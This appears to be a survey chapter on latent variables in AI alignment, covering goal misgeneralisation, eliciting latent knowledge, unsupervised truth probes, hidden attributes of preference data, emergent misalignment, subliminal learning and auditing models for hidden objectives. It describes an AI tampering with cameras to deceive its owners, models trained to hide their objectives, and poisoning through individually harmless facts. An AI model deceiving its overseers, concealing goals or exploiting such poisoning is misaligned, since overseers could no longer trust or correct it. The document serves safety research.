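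Richens and Everitt argue that we can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust agent, but this is true only in a limited sense. Their procedure starts with a list of the environment's variables and a known score, then varies each variable and records the agent's decisions. It can reveal how the listed variables affect one another, but it cannot discover unlisted ones. The theorem also concerns the information in an agent's decisions, not how the agent stores it, so an enormous table of correct decisions or a network with unreadable activations would satisfy it. Their demonstration used simulated environments with just two binary latent variables.

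### Pursuing the wrong variable

An agent with a good model of its environment can still pursue the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something that matched the intended goal only in training.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and collecting it earned 10 points, the only reward. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents did not fail for lack of practice. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent in the same way on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps.

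This is a purer form of the ambiguity that Lin and colleagues describe, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned exactly the same reward on every training level. More levels of the same kind could not have favoured one over the other. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) tested training with coins placed at random within the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere, including in the 80% of the level where it had never seen one. The training variation only had to separate the coin from the end of the level, without covering all the test conditions.

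The causal world-model theorem does not rule out this failure, because it applies to whatever score the agent does well on. An agent that reached the right-hand end efficiently under every possible change to the game would also need an accurate causal model. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other score defined on the same variables, so an accurate model would be equally useful to an agent seeking the coin and to one seeking the wall.

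The 2023 study also trained an agent with an algorithm called ACE, which continued to learn on levels with the coin in new places but received no information about reward there. This agent did go for the coin. The unlabelled levels helped because the coin and the end of the level were in different places. Outside a game, developers would first need to find situations in which pursuing the intended goal differs from pursuing its stand-in, and that is difficult if they do not know what the stand-in is.

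## Searching a model for what it knows without labels

In CoinRun, anyone watching could see the agent run past the coin, but a wrong goal is harder to notice when people cannot check the outcome directly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that operates the defences of an imaginary vault holding a diamond. A part of the system called the predictor works out what the camera will show under each possible plan, and the system picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. The video can show a safe diamond either because the plan keeps thieves out or because it tampers with the camera while a thief takes the diamond.

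To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The owners need a way to extract that information. More cameras would help, but a capable enough planner might tamper with those too.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple situations where they know what happened, including clumsy tampering that anyone could spot. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

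- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in the room, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal.
- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

After skilful tampering, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". They agree in every training situation, because people judged those situations correctly. This is a failure of identifiability, because people's answers in training fit both reporters equally well. Mistakes in those answers would favour the human simulator. If people misjudged 1% of the videos, the human simulator would copy their mistakes and fit perfectly, while the direct translator would appear to be wrong 1% of the time.

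In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark an agent's decisions and goals. They show that, under certain circumstances, correct feedback during training can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. But the vault's owners can reliably give correct feedback only when they can tell what happened.

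Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tell the model how flawed its feedback is. They trained a small language model to judge users' answers to addition problems, and rewarded it for agreeing even when the user was wrong. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the test prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 22% of wrong answers on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. Like data from several environments, the descriptions let the model learn how the feedback varies with the evaluator. The model still has to extrapolate to an evaluator less suggestible than any in training, and it failed in three of nine runs.

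### Contrast-Consistent Search

Another option is to use no human answers at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations using only the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
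2. Run the model on both and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activations from every "No" statement. Otherwise the difference between the two words would swamp everything else.
4. Train a probe that converts the activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the "Yes" and "No" statements are true.

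For each question, the probe's loss is

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term rewards consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence and is zero when either probability is 0. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Both terms are needed because the probe could make the first zero by always outputting 0.5, or the second zero by always outputting 0.

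The loss does not determine which of the two groups of statements is true. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible accuracies, and finding which is higher requires labels. They point out that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group, because joining a true statement to a false one with "and" gives a false statement.

They tested CCS on ten sets of questions, using models that were current in 2022, such as T5 and GPT-J. On average across five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% from asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct labels scored 83.7%.

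When prompts began with a series of wrongly answered questions, most models lost little accuracy, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model was 82.1% before and 83.8% after, which suggested that UnifiedQA still represented correct answers that it did not output. However, starting with a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from a tendency to imitate wrong answers. CCS also lost accuracy when it used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that generates the output.

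A simpler method that ignored negation did almost as well. It took the difference between the activations in each pair, found the direction along which these differences varied most, and split the questions into two groups along that direction. Its accuracy of 70.1% suggested that the consistency requirement added little.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent across negations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and let the probe output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Then the loss is

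$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0.$$

No probe can do better, yet this one answers every question by counting letters.

They also show that a corrected loss, which treats 0 and 1 alike, stays the same if we take any probe and replace both probabilities with one minus their value for any set of questions. This reverses the answers to those questions, so with 600 questions, $2^{600}$ different sets of answers have the same loss.

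These theorems leave open whether a simple probe can represent every set of answers, and whether training would find the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting features to the data to see which variable the methods would find. They mostly used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both statements in each pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Two standard clustering methods and many CCS probes sorted the reviews by the random word, but other CCS probes, trained from different starting points, did not.

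The second, more realistic distractor was a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, included in each prompt. The methods learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the statement, rather than found a representation of her beliefs. The distractor had less effect on a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the methods still tended to find Alice's opinion when she repeated it several times.

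In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. Alice never stated an opinion on the question being asked, but earlier examples showed that she was an anti-capitalist who refused to answer "company". Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, although they answered other questions well. The two clustering methods mostly gave the right answer.

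Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the information was still in the activations. The unsupervised methods were finding whichever variable stood out most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No".

More logical requirements might rule out random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt they would be enough. A capable language model is likely to represent what various people believe, because this helps it predict what they write. The beliefs of a political group or a famous scientist may be as logically consistent as the truth. Burns suggested there would be only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could check them one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including the human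 simulator. Varma (2024), in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, suggests looking for differences in how a network represents truth and other variables, which would provide evidence beyond consistency.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use much more of what a model has learned. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels D that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. It tries to maximise

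$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I(D),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives that label after reading the others as examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the claims are "lying is more harmless than honesty", "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so there are four possible sets of labels. Labels that mark honesty and hacking the tests as more harmless follow no obvious rule, so they are hard to predict from one another. Labels that mark honesty and correct code as more harmless fit a single concept. The opposite labels also fit a single concept, but the model assigns them a lower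 probability, presumably because it already associates the word "True" with true claims. CCS had no such way to tell a set of labels from its opposite.

Because there are far too many sets of labels to try them all, ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few claims at random (usually eight) and fix any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim and give it the label the model considers most likely, given the existing ones.
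3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls, accept it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search continues and as the fall in U gets larger.
5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The tasks were to check solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and decide which of two blog posts a man had written.

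| Task | ICM | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blog posts | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | Not tested |

For Alpaca, one person gave the comparison label for each example, and a majority vote of four people decided the test answers. The blog posts are the most relevant to superhuman models, because people scored only about 60% on them.

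They also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had earlier reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that a similar assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

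When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because this rule was unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem. ICM therefore assumes that the concept we want is already salient to the model in that task.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a related assumption precise in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define coherence as the log-probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. ICM optimises a close variant, in which each label is conditioned on all the others. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that favours coherent answers when some correct labels are available. The bound is best when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the correct answers. They offer a conjecture for learning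 without labels.

This assumption is plausible for school maths, which is mostly correct in the training text. It is less safe for the diamond. A set of labels recording what people would believe after watching each video can be free of contradictions and easy to predict, and it may well be more natural than the truth for a model trained on human writing.

Later experiments also suggest that ICM's benchmarks were easier than they looked. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones, presumably because examples make the task clear even when their labels are wrong. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap.

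They also found that information about the correct answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA test. The rule for contradictions required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. One question asks for the largest European city that does not host its country's government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all false. A model that confidently labelled London false would therefore get the other three right as well.

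When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples improved the results of training on correct labels by about 10 percentage points, but the simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to near chance. They did not test ICM at this size. This makes sense if large training runs teach a model new things, whereas unsupervised methods can only draw out what it has already learned.

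### Stress tests from 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three problems that real tasks are likely to have. Some other variable may be more salient than truth, almost all the training examples may have the same correct label, and some questions may have no answer that the model could know.

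They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The main methods and the assumptions behind them were as follows:

| Method | How it works | Why it might favour truth |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Finds a direction that gives consistent, confident answers | Truth is the most prominent direction of this kind |
| Principal components (PCA) | Finds the direction along which paired activations differ most | Truth causes most of the difference after normalisation |
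| Bootstrapped prompting | Feeds the model's answers back as examples for the next round | The model's first answers already lean towards truth |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger | The same direction represents truth in harder tasks |

Bootstrapped prompting served as a cheaper substitute for ICM, which they did not run.

Two approaches that might have helped were combining methods and using many probes at once. One combined method trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on correct labels for the easy task, in the hope that the easy labels would rule out distractors. The ensembles used 128 or 256 probes, which were random directions or principal components, in case some of them tracked truth. Each probe was weighted by its agreement with the rest of the ensemble or by its performance on the easy task.

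#### Salient distractors

In the first test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Canavan and colleagues added a cue that favoured one solution at random:

| Cue | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution | Down by more than 10 percentage points for most methods |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Within 5 points for most methods |
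| One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points for most methods |

Canavan and colleagues think this is because the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three cues. Cluster-norm groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately to remove distractors, but it did not noticeably help CCS or PCA with this cue.

They also used datasets that already contained two competing variables. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components still sorted statements by political leaning. On comments from news sites, most methods' answers matched whether a comment was toxic at least about as well as whether it was sexually explicit, even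 when the prompt asked whether it was sexually explicit. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on this dataset, so neither it nor the ensembles solved the problem in general.

#### Unbalanced examples

Someone who wants to detect malicious code will usually have examples that are nearly all harmless. Normalisation should make this imbalance a problem for CCS and PCA. If every claim in the training set is correct, every statement ending in "True" is true and every statement ending in "False" is false. Subtracting each group's average to remove the effect of the word then also removes the effect of truth.

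CCS and PCA did perform much worse on maths solutions when all the training examples were correct. But when all were incorrect, they performed as well as with balanced data or better, even though the same argument applies. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising.

The other test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Scores are AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which never uses those examples. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, where CCS reached about 0.75 with balanced data. A direction learned from comparing numbers may therefore carry over to detecting malware in one model but not in another.

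#### Questions without answers

For the third challenge, they mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low truth scores and the political claims scores in between. To measure this, they calculated

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)},$$

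where G is the set of scores for maths and X is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. If both sets have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If they have the same average but the maths scores are spread twice as widely, it is 80%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. Bootstrapped prompting was good at maths but overconfident about politics. CCS largely separated the two kinds of question from each other, which was an easy distinction because they looked so different.

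#### How far the results reach

These tests were generous in some ways. Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", and took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the ordinary maths data. They did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might do better, or models that deliberately hide what they know, which would probably be harder.

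The ensembles and combined methods sometimes did better than the others, but none was reliable across the challenges. This is a serious problem because the people who most need these methods have no labels to check them against. If a company used one to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice, and the method tracked something other than the truth, the company might not find out until after a disaster.

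## Hidden variables in training data and the behaviour they teach

When a model learns something its developers did not intend, the cause is often in its training data. Developers can search the data as well as the model, and can search the data before training starts. But datasets rarely have labels for the attributes that turn out to matter. A collection of chats may record which of two answers a person preferred, but not that one of them flattered the person.

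Researchers find such attributes by describing every item with a large set of features and testing which features predict the label or occur together more often than expected by chance. They then describe the results in words. Suppose 10% of 10,000 chats contain a medical question and 4% contain flattery. If the two were independent, about 40 chats would contain both. If 160 do, a model trained on these chats might learn to flatter people who ask medical questions, even though no single chat looks unusual.

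### What people reward without saying so

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply this approach to preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers use these choices to train reward models. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using, on average, 4 of 32 learned features.
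2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask what distinguishes the responses. A second language model applies this description to 300 other pairs. Keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with it.
3. Estimate how the feature is related to people's choices, for responses of equal length.

The third step fits the model

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

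where z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts any number into a probability. Without the length term, any feature of long answers would look popular if people simply liked long answers.

These are some of the attributes they found in five datasets:

| Dataset | Attribute of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
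| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance | +10 |

Movva and colleagues found that the features predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an uninterpretable reward model. The features therefore captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, and the rest may include unnamed attributes. In one dataset, some people had explained their choices in writing, and a language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features. It also judged that 33% matched at least one of four random inactive features, so its matching was fairly lenient.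 Three outside researchers rated all 47 of the predictive features as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

These results don't show why people chose as they did. They more likely rejected the advice about sustainability because it was irrelevant to the questions than because they disliked environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

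The researchers had stronger evidence about refusals, because they changed the data and retrained the model. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, users often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on these choices scored 8.9% on a set of safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other kinds of questions.

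The method can find only attributes that differ between the two responses in a pair. If both responses to every question are equally flattering, people's choices can't show whether they like flattery. The method also depends on what the embeddings represent. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

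### Letting a language model propose the variables

*What's In My Human Feedback?* finds features first and then describes them. *GenZ* (Jojic and Jojic, 2025) instead revises the descriptions during the search. In one example, the aim is to predict the pattern of users' ratings for a film. A language model judges whether descriptions such as "historical war film" apply to each film, and a statistical model predicts the ratings from these yes-or-no answers.

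The method treats each answer as a noisy measurement of a latent variable z, so the ratings y can overrule it:

$$\frac{P(z=1 \mid \text{film}, y)}{P(z=0 \mid \text{film}, y)} = \frac{P(z=1 \mid \text{film})}{P(z=0 \mid \text{film})} \times \frac{p(y \mid z=1)}{p(y \mid z=0)}.$$

Suppose the language model labels a film as not fitting a description, and such labels are wrong 10% of the time. The odds that the description applies are then 1 to 9. If the film's ratings are 20 times as likely when the description applies as when it doesn't, the odds become 20 to 9, or a probability of 69%. The method moves the film into the group that fits the description, then prompts the language model with examples from both groups to describe how they differ. The answer becomes the new description, and the process repeats.

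On house prices, this gave a median error of 12%, compared with 38% for GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 relied on general knowledge, so part of the gap probably comes from the statistical model's access to local prices. For films, the descriptions predicted the rating patterns about as well as 4,000 user ratings would have.

If a description successfully predicts the outcome for new items, it picks out something related to that outcome, but it may not be the right description. Jojic and Jojic illustrate their prompt with one group containing *Armageddon*, *The Rock*, *Lethal Weapon 4*, *Con Air* and *Twister*, and another containing *Mystic River*, *Lost in Translation*, *Collateral*, *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Big Fish*. "Action film" is a natural description of the first group, but "released in the 1990s" separates the groups perfectly, because the first five films came out between 1996 and 1998 and the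 other five in 2003 or 2004. We would need quiet dramas from 1997 or more action films from 2004 to tell which description fits better.

A feature that predicts an outcome may not cause it. If "granite worktops" predicts high house prices because houses in rich neighbourhoods tend to have them, installing them may add little to a house's value. A language model can also propose only features that it can describe in words.

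Language models can also suggest names for latent variables that a causal search has found. The statistical evidence supports the grouping of the observed variables, but not the name. To choose between "verbal skill" and "years of schooling", for example, we would need to measure one of them.

### Models that work out what nobody told them

Language models can also infer latent variables during training, without anyone asking them to. This is a form of out-of-context reasoning, which *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines as reaching a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the text the model is processing.

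The clearest demonstration is in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No training example gave its location, but the distances together determine it. One distance puts it on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third generally identifies which point is correct. After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

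Each unknown city had about 5,000 training examples, with noise added to the distances. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't simply pick the nearest one. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, although they did not let it reason step by step.

In other tests, models trained on single coin flips could report whether a coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them, such as "divide by 3 and round down", and compute its inverse. The ability was unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so newer models may infer more.

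Models can learn facts about themselves in the same way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models trained to choose risky options could report that they were risky. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained on insecure code could also report that their code was insecure.

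Sometimes the inferred variable is much broader than the training data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also built a dataset of 90 facts that match Hitler's biography but are individually harmless, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*. Checking the facts one at a time would reveal no reason to filter any of them out.

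A prompt alone can have this effect. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical facts of this kind. After about ten facts, it began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The change followed an S-shaped curve, as we would expect if each fact multiplied the odds of a persona. For example, if the odds start at one in a million and each fact is four times as likely under that persona as otherwise, ten facts make the odds about even. Five more make them about 1,000 to 1.

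#### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents a filter for knowledge related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain no more than two terms from a list and pass without further review. A classifier checks the rest, using less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

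*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites evidence that careful document filtering is very effective at suppressing dangerous capabilities. It also notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. *Connecting the Dots* suggests one possible explanation, since ordinary laboratory protocols may contain hints about the deleted material.

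The experiments do not show that a model could reconstruct a method for making a weapon. Thousands of measurements pointed to a single city that GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about. A laboratory method has many steps, and scattered hints might reveal only a few. But developers cannot establish what documents imply together by checking them one at a time, so they also need to test what the trained model has learned.

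### The persona behind emergent misalignment

A model that can infer a historical period from bird names may also infer a character from bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single area, such as car maintenance. When someone asked the resulting model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. This spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

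To find what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and selected 1,000 features for further tests. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

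Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text. Making a malicious or sarcastic character more active can make bad car advice more likely, but that character also gives bad advice on other subjects. The training examples did not distinguish giving bad advice about cars from giving bad advice in general, just as the training levels in CoinRun did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

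The feature also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The misalignment was easy to reverse, since training on 35 small batches of secure code reduced it to 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues knew what behaviour they were looking for, which made the search easier. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone who didn't know the behaviour would have had to read all 100 descriptions and recognise which ones mattered.

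In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Most of the 200 features with the largest rises had no obvious connection to alignment, and the size of a feature's rise did not predict how well it worked for steering. They chose about 30 features per model by reading the descriptions, and about 20% of these produced misalignment. Random features from the same 200 almost never did, so the descriptions were useful. One feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

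Vetter and colleagues looked for the source of these features in a million web pages. The pages that activated them most included stories about villains and accounts of domination, but also sarcastic writing on many subjects. When they fine-tuned models on cleaned-up versions of such pages, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When they fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the pages, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0% misalignment under the same training settings.

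So both the subject and the form of the text matter. The researchers could not tell whether the effect of form came from the question-and-answer format or from some property of machine-written text. Their tests also don't show how the original pages affect a model during pretraining, when it may first learn its personas.

### Traits that leave no readable trace

In all these examples, a person could in principle connect the training text with the resulting behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where this seems impossible. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misalignment could spread in the same way.

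The published version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that a student model picked up a teacher model's trait from training data even after the researchers had removed references to the trait, but only when both models started from the same base model.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose both models begin with the same weights, and training on owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on some unrelated inputs. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

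$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0,$$

where η is a small positive number. The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and usually move partly along it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. In a student with a different starting point, the same numbers would push on unrelated weights.

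Real students take many steps and learn from samples of the teacher's text, so this calculation is not a full explanation. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

Screening the data is difficult because the hidden variable is a property of the model that wrote the text. A method that describes each item in words would find only numbers. Checking where the data came from may be more useful, because a developer who knows that the teacher and student share a base model can test the teacher for unwanted traits.

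### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

Because data that look harmless can still teach bad behaviour, developers also need to examine the finished model. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether people could do this. *Diff Mining* (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers trained a model to believe 52 false claims about what reward models favour, then trained it to hide this. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Another was that they penalise certain code in the programming language Kotlin. The model's hidden objective was a common cause of many habits that would otherwise seem unrelated.

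*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The study also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message. These messages can reveal things the model has learned to conceal when it answers as an assistant.

*Diff Mining* later recovered some of the same biases by looking for words that fine-tuning had made more likely. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" ranked highly, as did "AI", which pointed to the theme that connects the biases.

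Auditing a single model is a small test, and people cannot repeat the audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, training each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

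| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing answers that begin with chosen words, from many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

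Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. With one set of models that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that contained the expected test answers. The features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Such evidence helps only if the agent can form the right hypothesis from it, so a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same features.

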